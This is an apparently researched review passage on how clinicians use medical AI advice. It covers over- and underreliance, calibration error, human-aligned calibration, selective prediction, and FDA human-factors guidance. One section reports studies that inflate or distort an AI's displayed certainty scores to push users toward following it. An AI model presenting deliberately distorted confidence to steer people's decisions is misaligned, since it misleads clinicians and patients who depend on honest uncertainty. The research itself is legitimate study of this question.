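In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts mostly talked about technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, and their needs depended on their role and setting. They valued insights that were new to them and fitted the context, and some learned how a system behaved by experimenting with it. They also reported little legal or organizational support for responding to uncertainty or errors. A low certainty score is of little use to a doctor who has no time for a second look and no colleague to ask.

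Sixteen interviews in one country can't show how common these views are, and what clinicians say they need may differ from what improves their decisions. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' assessments of language models' reasoning with the models' benchmark scores and also found a gap between the two.

Humpherys and Jones note that several researchers have called for medical AI to communicate its uncertainty. Calibration helps, but it describes groups of patients, and the doctor has to decide about one woman. The doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as the woman's family history of ovarian cancer. Testing the model alone can't show how well the doctor combines that information with the model's output.

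### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual definitions of overreliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong and underreliance as rejecting it when it is right. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice automation bias.

Imagine two hospitals that use the same model on 100 scans with a yes/no question. The model is right on 80 of them.

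| | Hospital A accepts | Hospital A rejects | Hospital B accepts | Hospital B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 scans) | 79 | 1 | 68 | 12 |
| Model wrong (20 scans) | 15 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

Doctors at each hospital get 84 of 100 scans right, four more than the model alone. But 15 of the 16 mistakes at hospital A come from overreliance, while 12 of the 16 at hospital B come from underreliance. A warning on doubtful scans might help at A but could make things worse at B, where the doctors already reject too much good advice.

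Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers should therefore measure both accuracy and reliance. They also point out that accuracy can rise simply because people accept more advice. If doctors accept 70% of this model's answers at random, they get 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 scans right. If a new display makes them accept 90% at random, they get 74 right. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show a 12-point gain from the display, although the doctors are no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

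Even the table above leaves something out. Perhaps the doctors at hospital A would have made ten of their 15 overreliance mistakes without any advice, so that the model misled them on only five scans. To find out, researchers ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. They can then calculate two shares:

- When the doctor is wrong at first and the model is right, how often does she switch to the right answer?
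- When she is right at first and the model is wrong, how often does she keep her answer?

The method also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in practice people often see the advice before forming their own opinion, and that someone who has committed to a first answer may be reluctant to change it.

### Comparing doctors with an ideal decision-maker

These measures all score decisions by how the case turned out. But a doctor who follows a model that is right in 95% of similar cases hasn't made a poor choice just because the model is wrong in this one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's first opinion, the AI's advice and the case itself. The ideal decision-maker doesn't know the correct answer, but knows how often the person and the AI are each right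 in cases that look like this one, and follows whichever has the better expected result.

Suppose doctors and a model disagree on 100 scans. The model has a high certainty score on 60 of them and is right on 45 of those 60. It has a low score on the other 40 and is right on 10 of them. The doctors are right whenever the model is wrong.

| Who decides | Follows model when its certainty is high | Follows model when its certainty is low | Expected correct decisions |
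|---|---|---|---|
| Always the doctors' first opinion | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 45 |
| Always the model | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 55 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 75 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the model 80 times | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 65 |
| Doctors at clinic C | 56 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 61 |
| Doctors at clinic D | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 55 |

The baseline is the better of the two simple policies, here 55 for always following the model. The most that anyone could gain from having both opinions is 75 − 55 = 20 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues express a group's shortfall from the ideal as a share of that possible gain and split it in two:

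Reliance loss = (ideal − ideal at the group's reliance level) / (ideal − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (ideal at the group's reliance level − actual) / (ideal − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The doctors at clinic C follow the model 80 times, when 60 would be best. Their reliance loss is (75 − 65)/20 = 0.5 and their discrimination loss is (65 − 61)/20 = 0.2. The doctors at clinic D follow it 60 times, so they have no reliance loss. But they follow it on the wrong scans, so their discrimination loss is 1 and they do no better than if they had always followed the model. Clinic C's doctors should follow the model less often. Clinic D's doctors have the kind of problem that uncertainty estimates are meant to solve, and they need to pay more attention to the certainty score.

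Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments, none of them clinical. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their opinions. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In another, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They achieved complementarity, but captured only a small part of the possible gain. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall, nearly all of which was discrimination loss.

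If that pattern holds for clinicians, general advice to trust the AI less (or more) won't help much. However, the size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Law school questions and scans are usually unique, so nobody can directly observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as the full truth, which lets the ideal decision-maker use hindsight to pick the right adviser almost every time and makes the shortfall look larger. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

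### How much could a model add?

In later work the same group used the ideal decision-maker to estimate what a model could contribute. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of an AI's output to a person as:

best expected result using the person's decisions and the AI's output − best expected result using the person's decisions alone

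By this definition, a model that always agrees with the doctor adds nothing, even if both are excellent, while a weaker model that detects things the doctor misses may add a lot. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes the value of the AI's signal alone, which benchmarks measure, from the joint value of the human and AI signals, which assistance depends on. Both papers describe an upper limit on the AI's benefit, since people may misread its output or give it the wrong weight.

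Guo and colleagues tested how much of the possible value of an AI's estimates people get in practice. They asked 421 online participants to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One model used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. In theory, this model could lower participants' error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other. The table shows how much the error actually fell.

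| | Model with extra information | Model without |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reduction in error | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Actual reduction, all displays | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Actual reduction, useful features highlighted | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |

(The actual reductions can exceed the possible ones because the theory starts from the best use of people's first guesses, with any consistent bias already corrected.) Across all displays, the model that could add more than twice as much lowered errors by only 0.3 points more. The difference grew to 1.6 points when the display highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. With the better model, those highlights reduced errors by about a point more than the same predictions shown without an explanation. The task was artificial, and the researchers had built the complementary information into it, but the display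 clearly affected how much people gained from a model.

They found a larger loss in data from an earlier experiment on detecting faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the task, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained about 30%, less than half of what copying the AI would have preserved.

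The group's one medical example uses chest X-rays and the reports that radiologists wrote about them. Guo and colleagues trained five models to predict abnormal results on two blood tests. The reports and each model's predictions contained information about the results that the other lacked, with only small differences between models. This suggests that radiologists and models could complement each other, but the radiologists weren't trying to predict blood tests when they wrote the reports, and none of them saw a model's output. A hospital could use this kind of calculation to rule out models that have nothing to add before asking doctors to test them.

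### Measuring teams over time

A single experiment also can't show whether doctors learn to use a model better or gradually stop checking it. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes measuring whether people are ready to work with an AI by using records of what they accept, change and reject. He sorts the measures into four groups:

| Question | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Accuracy of person and AI together, compared with each alone |
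| How did people use the AI? | Wrong advice accepted; right answers changed to wrong ones; how strongly acceptance depends on whether the AI is right |
| What went wrong? | Harm caused by the advice; near misses; cases escalated to someone else |
| What changed over time? | Match between users' confidence and their accuracy; whether skills carry over to new cases or model versions |

The third usage measure differs clearly between hospitals A and B. Doctors at A accept 99% of the model's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, a difference of 24 points. Doctors at B accept 85% and 20%, a difference of 65 points. B's doctors are much better at telling good advice from bad, but they reject so many right answers that their accuracy is no higher than A's.

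Lee prefers such records to questionnaires because people's stated trust often predicts their behaviour poorly. But a hospital can count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one only if the software stores their first opinion and someone later establishes the true diagnosis. Lee also leaves open which measures will work across different fields, so a hospital can't yet look up what a good value is.

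Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan want researchers to judge the clinician and the AI as a pair, according to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their 2026 article in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. They see language models as partners in reasoning rather than fixed calculators, and think removing a model's biases may not by itself improve care. Their test is whether the pair does better than human reasoning alone, which is an easier standard than complementarity. In the video experiment, a pair could pass this test and still do worse than the AI alone.

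### What guidelines and regulators ask for

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, comes close to what supporters of this view want. It asks researchers to report how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds. It also covers usability and how users' performance changes with practice. But it only sets standards for reporting, so a study can follow it in full and still find that the AI made decisions worse.

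The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches the matter through human factors, the study of how people use devices and what mistakes they make. It issued final guidance in May 2026 on what evidence companies should submit. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing in July, describes three categories:

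- Category 1 covers changes that don't affect how people use a device. The company submits a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 covers devices for which the company can justify not submitting new test results, for instance because there are no critical tasks. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all.
- Category 3 covers devices that need a full report, including tests with users.

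A device with a critical task doesn't automatically fall into category 3. The FDA's final guidance added a step in which companies consider how complex the interface is, how people have used it in the past and whether existing safeguards are adequate (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*).

In one of FDA's own examples, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract and leaves the interface unchanged. FDA places this change in category 1, so under this guidance the company doesn't need to submit new tests with doctors. But the new algorithm may make different mistakes, and doctors who had learned when to doubt the old one may doubt the new one at the wrong moments. The guidance concerns only what companies submit, and FDA stresses that they should consider human factors during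 development in any case. Lenz also advises companies to have test results ready, because reviewers may ask for them.

Human factors tests also have a narrower purpose than the studies that supporters of this view want. They can show that doctors understand a displayed risk of 12% and operate the software safely, but they don't usually compare the doctors' diagnoses with and without the software.

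FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices deals more directly with uncertainty. According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, it emphasizes the risk that users will misinterpret an output, even if the device is physically simple to use. Emergo suggests that manufacturers consider displaying confidence levels and requiring users to check the AI's work when confidence is low. MedTech Dive reported that the head of FDA's device centre plans to finalize the guidance.

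### What agreement leaves out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), who study clinicians at work, argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the field, including their own earlier work, has judged AI too narrowly, mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the model's own task.

They first object that doctors often neither accept nor reject an output. A doctor who sees a 12% risk with a low certainty score might order another scan. Researchers who record only whether her diagnosis matches the model's would miss the scan, though ordering it may be the best use of the score. Wrong advice can even help if it prompts a test or early follow-up that the patient turns out to need.

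They also object that experiments often give the AI an unrealistic role. In a typical study, the doctor reviews a case, sees the prediction and then decides. In a hospital, the same prediction might arrive as an alert after she has placed the order, too late to be useful. Or she might find a use for it that nobody planned, such as explaining a decision to a patient or colleague. Software can also save time without changing any diagnosis, a benefit that would count as zero under the strict version of this view.

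*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper and doesn't measure how large these other benefits are. Some would be easy to measure in a study, such as reading time, extra tests and the time to the right treatment. Researchers should choose these outcomes in advance, because a study with enough outcomes will probably find one that improved by chance. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep reliance measures but suggest more realistic tasks, such as having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting one.

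### Slow, small and tied to one display

Critics rightly object that these studies are large and expensive. If an uncertainty display raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, researchers would need roughly 2,600 independent readings with the display and 2,600 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They can reduce the number by having the same clinicians read the same scans with and without the display, but clinicians' time is still expensive. By contrast, computing ECE for another model costs almost nothing once the test cases exist.

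Overreliance is especially hard to measure for accurate models, because it can occur only when the model is wrong. If a model errs on 5% of scans, a study with 200 scans includes about ten errors. Researchers can add more scans that the model gets wrong, but participants may then notice that it is often wrong and trust it less than they would in practice.

The results may also not carry over to other settings. In the house-price experiment, the same predictions produced different gains when they were displayed differently, and Sivaraman and colleagues warn against applying results from an AI that acts as an assistant to one that acts as an alarm. A developer may replace the model before the study ends.

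Simpler methods can reduce the number of experiments needed. A value-of-information calculation on old records can eliminate models that could add little, and calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would perform can show in advance whether an experiment has any chance of finding complementarity. Once a model is in use, records of the kind Lee describes can replace some of the repeated experiments. But none of these methods can show what a hospital's doctors will do with a new display before they have used it. Hospitals could skip much of the testing if an easily computed statistic such as calibration error reliably predicted which model leads to better decisions.

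## Does better calibration lead to better joint decisions?

The argument for calibration assumes that a doctor compares the model's probability with her decision threshold and acts on the result. If she does, correcting a miscalibrated model should improve her decisions, or at least not make them worse. This may not hold if she misreads the probability, for instance by treating a 10% risk as if it were larger. It may also not hold if she has information that the model's inputs leave out, because a probability that is correct given those inputs can be wrong once her information is included.

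Hullman and colleagues point out that arguments for calibrated probabilities rarely state the assumption that the decision-maker has no information beyond what the model has. Where this assumption holds, they would expect full automation to produce the best decisions, and the doctor may be there mainly for liability reasons. But hospitals often want a doctor involved because they expect her to have information that the model doesn't.

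### Why calibrated probabilities can be hard to use

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a doctor who uses a model's probabilities in the obvious way may be unable to make the best decisions, even if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If such a doctor would refer a woman based on the doctor's own suspicion and the model's probability, the doctor would also refer any woman for whom one of the two is higher and the other is no lower. The researchers call such a rule monotone and regard it as a mark of a rational decision-maker.

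The example below adds numbers to one from their proof. A doctor examines 600 women with ovarian masses and rates her suspicion of cancer as low, medium or high. The model then estimates each woman's risk of cancer as 8%, 11% or 20%. The table cells show how many women have cancer.

| Doctor's suspicion | Model: 8% | Model: 11% | Model: 20% | Cancer rate in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 100 | no women | no women | 2% |
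| Medium | 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 | no women | 11% |
| High | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 14% |
| Cancer rate in column | 8% | 11% | 20% | |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and cancer is more common among the women who worry the doctor more. The problem is that, of the 100 women with high suspicion and a model risk of 11%, only two have cancer. This could happen if some kind of benign mass looks alarming to the doctor and slightly raises the model's risk estimate.

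With a 10% threshold, the best policy is to refer the three groups in which 20% have cancer. This policy refers women with medium suspicion and a model risk of 11%, but not women with high suspicion and the same model risk. A monotone rule can't refer the first group without also referring the second, so the best monotone rule refers all four groups, which finds two more cancers but also causes 98 more false alarms.

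| Who decides | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42 | 258 | 0.022 |
| Doctor alone | 64 | 436 | 0.026 |
| Best monotone rule using both | 62 | 338 | 0.041 |
| Best possible rule using both | 60 | 240 | 0.056 |

The doctor could achieve the result in the last row if she knew the numbers in the first table. But few people would think to check whether, among the women who worry her most, a model risk of 11% is more reassuring than one of 8%. A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The proof also covers models that output the true probability given everything in the scan, because the doctor's suspicion may depend on information that isn't in the scan.

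The developer can fix this problem by calibrating the model separately within each level of the doctor's suspicion. For women with high suspicion, the developer replaces 8%, 11% and 20% with the observed rates of 20%, 2% and 20%. For those with medium suspicion, 8% becomes 2% and 11% becomes 20%, and for those with low suspicion, 8% becomes 2%. A doctor who now refers every woman with a displayed risk above 10% gets the best possible result. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property human-aligned calibration. ECE is zero before and after the change, so it doesn't reflect the improvement, but the Brier score falls from 0.096 to 0.090.

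They also proved a limit on the damage when alignment is imperfect. Let α be the largest fall in the actual cancer rate between two groups when neither the doctor's suspicion nor the model's probability falls. In the example, α is 0.18, the drop from 20% to 2%. Some monotone rule then comes at least this close to the best possible average result:

Loss per patient ≤ α × (B + 1.5 × H)

B and H are the benefit and harm of treatment, as in the threshold rule. The limit is loose. With B = 9 and H = 1, it allows a loss of 1.89 per woman, while the actual loss in the example is 0.13.

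The repair requires the doctor to record her suspicion before she sees the model's output, and the developer to have enough past cases at every level of suspicion. Halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many cases. If a new doctor says "high" more readily than her predecessors, the corrections will be wrong for her.

### Does alignment predict how useful advice is?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in existing data on 471 members of the American public. Participants estimated when paintings were made, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether someone had a high income, first without advice and then with it. Advice improved their judgments on all four tasks, but they outperformed the advice itself only on the cities task, where alignment was best.

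That fits the theory, but the results on the other tasks fit it less well. On the income task, which had the worst alignment, people with advice had an AUROC of 79.9%, almost the same as the advice alone (80.0%). On the paintings task, where alignment was much better, their AUROC was well below that of the advice alone (82.0% against 86.7%). The four tasks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment, and the paper states that its conclusions should be treated with caution.

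The same two researchers then controlled alignment in an experiment. For *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 members of the public to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw.

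When participants' first guesses were not the best bet, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best bet than those in the least aligned group. Judged by measured ECE, the least aligned group would have looked the best calibrated, since its ECE was 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the others.

The 15-point gap probably overstates the effect of alignment. In the least aligned group, the visible cards tended to support the AI's estimate when it was wrong, so these participants also had worse evidence of their own. And the best result a monotone rule could achieve hardly differed between the groups, so the theorem explains little of the gap.

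A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were biased in the same way as the least aligned group's. For this group, the researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities to improve alignment, using data from 302 other players. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants ended up with the best bet about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this increase was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. So far, improving alignment seems to improve decisions only slightly.

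### When exaggerated certainty helps

If people underuse good advice, a developer might get better decisions by exaggerating the model's certainty. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this on members of the public with the four tasks just described. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074). In preliminary data, people who saw the advice left their answer unchanged about half the time.

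The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose a new certainty score for each answer:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and a and b are both positive. The recommended answer stays the same. If a and b were both 1, a score of 60% would become 80%, and no score would be below 73%.

The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated scores. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

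The conditions strongly favoured exaggeration. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Clinicians and models are often closer in accuracy. In Farzaneh and colleagues' study of lung X-rays, the model was only about 4 points more accurate than the physicians, which leaves much less to gain from persuading physicians to follow it and more to lose when it is wrong.

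### When miscalibration hurts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average certainty score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| AI's average certainty | Gain in accuracy from advice | Wrong advice adopted | Right advice rejected |
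|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | not compared | 83% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 28% | 73% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 41% | not compared |

Miscalibration of just 10 points reduced the benefit participants got from the advice by around 40%. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the miscalibration.

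In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback on practice questions. About three quarters of the participants now recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, including the right ones, and overall results did not significantly improve. Warning people that a model is overconfident may therefore be a poor substitute for recalibrating it.

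The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of exaggerating confidence depends on how much people already rely on the advice and how accurate it is. The advice in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study was about 80% to 90% accurate on the tasks where exaggeration helped most, while the AI in Li and colleagues' study was right on 70% of the photographs. The tasks and displays also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

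Better calibration can also fail to change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public rain forecasts or predictions about whether borrowers would repay a loan. Recalibration cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to the predictions. Decisions did move closer when the researchers also adjusted the predictions using prospect theory, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

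With the settings in this study, people would treat a stated 90% as about 79%, so the software displays a higher number to compensate. It would also display a 10% risk as about 4.5%. That would be dangerous in the ovarian example, because a doctor who takes the number literally and uses a 5% threshold would not refer a woman whose actual risk is 10%. The experiment measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were good.

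### Learning from a miscalibrated model

Clinicians would use a model for months or years, and its scores could change how they judge cases without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment from November, tested this with 300 novices recruited online. They estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback on the true answer and 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, then took a test without feedback or AI predictions.

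All participants learned from the same network, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the images. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability term of its Brier score, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy started at around 70% and rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices had begun with far too many extreme answers, and the cautious display made their answers less extreme in general, but they didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt.

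Participants took this test without AI, so it doesn't show that cautious scores improve joint decisions. Combined with Vodrahalli and colleagues' results, it suggests a conflict, because exaggerated scores may improve immediate decisions while cautious scores may improve the user's own judgment. Experienced clinicians may not share the novices' tendency to give extreme answers, in which case cautious scores could make them underconfident.

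People can also learn to correct a model's certainty scores in their heads. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, with immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time. The task was presented as counting coloured dots, but the counts were equal, so only the certainty score was useful.

| AI's certainty scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
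|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, scores that were too high or too low did no lasting harm. Reversed scores were much harder to handle. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula much like the one for exaggerating advice:

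log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's certainty score

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its scores, and people adjust both after each error. In the group whose AI was overconfident, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose to almost 3. With those values, a participant who at first took a score of 60% to mean the AI had about a 70% chance of being right would end up taking it to mean about a one-in-three chance. The AI was almost always wrong at that score, so the correction was still too small.

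The task made learning unusually easy. An ideal observer could have judged the AI's answers with 97% accuracy from the scores alone, participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the answers, and feedback was instant. In practice, a doctor may wait weeks for the tissue result after referring a woman for surgery, and may never get a definite answer if the mass is only monitored. Physicians also can't be relied on to work out a model's accuracy unaided. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians asked to judge an AI's reliability overestimated its accuracy by about 30%, and their diagnoses were no better than those of physicians who weren't asked.

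### Is it acceptable to tune scores to sway people?

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their exaggerated advice can mislead users, and they don't propose using it in practice. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also rejects covert misreporting. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version altered for teaching.

Apart from the ethics, tuned scores may not work for long. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people don't adapt, and they gave participants no feedback on individual questions. Li and Steyvers' participants, who did get feedback, had largely learned to discount inflated scores within 50 trials. If clinicians did the same, the exaggeration would stop working, and exaggerating more would help only until they adjusted again. Scores are also tuned to the typical user, so they would push a doctor who already follows the model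 too often to follow it even more.

Recalibrating a model can also cause problems. Doctors who have learned to discount an overconfident model may keep doing so after an update calibrates it, so the hospital should tell them about the change.

Human-aligned calibration is largely not deceptive, because it treats the doctor's opinion as evidence and adjusts the displayed risk to reflect both that opinion and the model's original estimate. But a doctor who doesn't know that her opinion is already included might count her own suspicion twice, once in the displayed risk and again when she decides how to act on it.

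### Testing clinicians

None of the experiments that varied calibration or alignment tested clinicians, who may respond differently. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569). In an earlier study, members of the public who dated paintings were more easily swayed by both right and wrong advice. Exaggerated confidence scores might help dermatologists more than the public, because dermatologists ignore so much good advice. The scores might also have no effect on dermatologists.

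*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) comes closest to testing with clinicians whether better calibration improves joint decisions. In the experiment, 28 American professionals, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. They trusted the AI more when it showed high certainty scores, but their diagnoses were somewhat worse. When the scores were low, they agreed with the AI less and spent more time on each image. However, the researchers didn't vary calibration, and everyone used the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

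A decisive experiment would randomly assign clinicians to one of four displays of the same model: calibrated scores, exaggerated scores, overly cautious scores, or scores calibrated within each level of the clinician's suspicion. The first three would show the same recommended diagnoses and rank patients identically, so only the numbers would differ. Clinicians would record their suspicion before seeing the output, and the researchers would compare the net benefit of their final decisions at a threshold agreed in advance. Using stored cases with proven diagnoses would let the researchers test misleading scores without risk to patients.

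If the effect were as small as in the card game, say 2 percentage points, the study would need about 240 clinicians reading 100 scans each. It would need fewer clinicians if each one used all four displays, but habits learned with one display could carry over to the next.

If calibrated scores led to better decisions than both the exaggerated and the cautious ones, hospitals would have good reason to prefer calibrated models. If the fourth display led to even better decisions, hospitals would also need to know how a model's scores relate to their own clinicians' judgments, which ECE can't measure. The researchers should then continue the study for several months, with feedback as slow and incomplete as it is in a clinic, before switching some clinicians to a differently calibrated version of the model. That would show whether clinicians learn to correct the model's scores and how many mistakes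 they make when the correction no longer fits.

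## Do clinicians behave as simulated evaluations assume?

Researchers usually take the doctors' errors in a joint risk-coverage curve from stored readings made without AI. Those who do this, as the CoDoC team did, assume that a doctor decides a deferred case exactly as she would if the AI didn't exist.

This assumption lets researchers use one set of doctors' readings to compute the joint error of any model at any cut-off. Konuk and colleagues compared seven models this way. Testing each model with live doctors at ten levels of coverage would have taken 70 experiments.

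But telling a doctor that the model has deferred gives her information. She may think the case is hard, and then look longer or abandon a sound first impression. Or she may take the deferral as a hint that the model found nothing. If the software covers several diseases and withholds its prediction for only one, the predictions she can see may draw her attention away from the missing one. A doctor who reads only deferred cases also sees a harder mix of cases than the doctors who made the stored readings.

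### An experiment with withheld predictions

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025, revised 2026), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 259 clinicians from nine US states to see whether they behave as simulated evaluations assume. The researchers name Farzaneh and colleagues' study of lung X-rays as one that relies on this assumption. Michael Sjoding worked on both studies.

The clinicians read written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray and laboratory results. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was from 0 to 100, then decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

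An AI model had made 135 predictions, one for each patient and cause, and 75% of them were right. The researchers used the known diagnoses to pick out 28 predictions, of which only about 10% were right. They never withheld the other 107, which were 91% right. Each clinician read nine cases:

- The first three cases came without any AI.
- On the other six, a randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction, including the bad ones.
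- The remaining 134 clinicians saw "the model defers to you" in place of each of the 28 bad predictions, alongside the model's other predictions for the same patient.

Before starting the AI cases, clinicians in the last group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model was making no prediction either way.

The table shows what clinicians did about the 28 patient-cause pairs with bad predictions. It gives missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unneeded treatments as a share of those they didn't need. The diagnosis rows work the same way.

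| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw those predictions. A simulation based on the unaided readings would have predicted that clinicians miss 31% of needed treatments on deferred cases, but they missed 42%. This increase of 11 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms as Jabbour and colleagues report it, was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

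(The rows come from separate statistical models and don't quite fit together. With 42% of needed treatments missed and 41% of unneeded ones given, accuracy should be 58% or 59%. The same calculation gives about 64% without AI, so the fall is still around 6 points.)

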